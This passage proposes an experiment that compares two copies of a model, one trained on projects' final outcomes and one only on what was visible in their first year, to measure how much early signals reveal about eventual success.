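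Developers could test the argument more directly by training two copies of a model on records of old projects. One copy would learn from the final outcomes, and the other only from what people could see in each project's first year. Both would then predict which projects succeeded in a set neither had seen. If the second copy did nearly as well as the first, it would have learned from early signals most of what can be learned from the outcomes. If it did much worse, the difference would be what can only be learned by waiting years for the outcomes.
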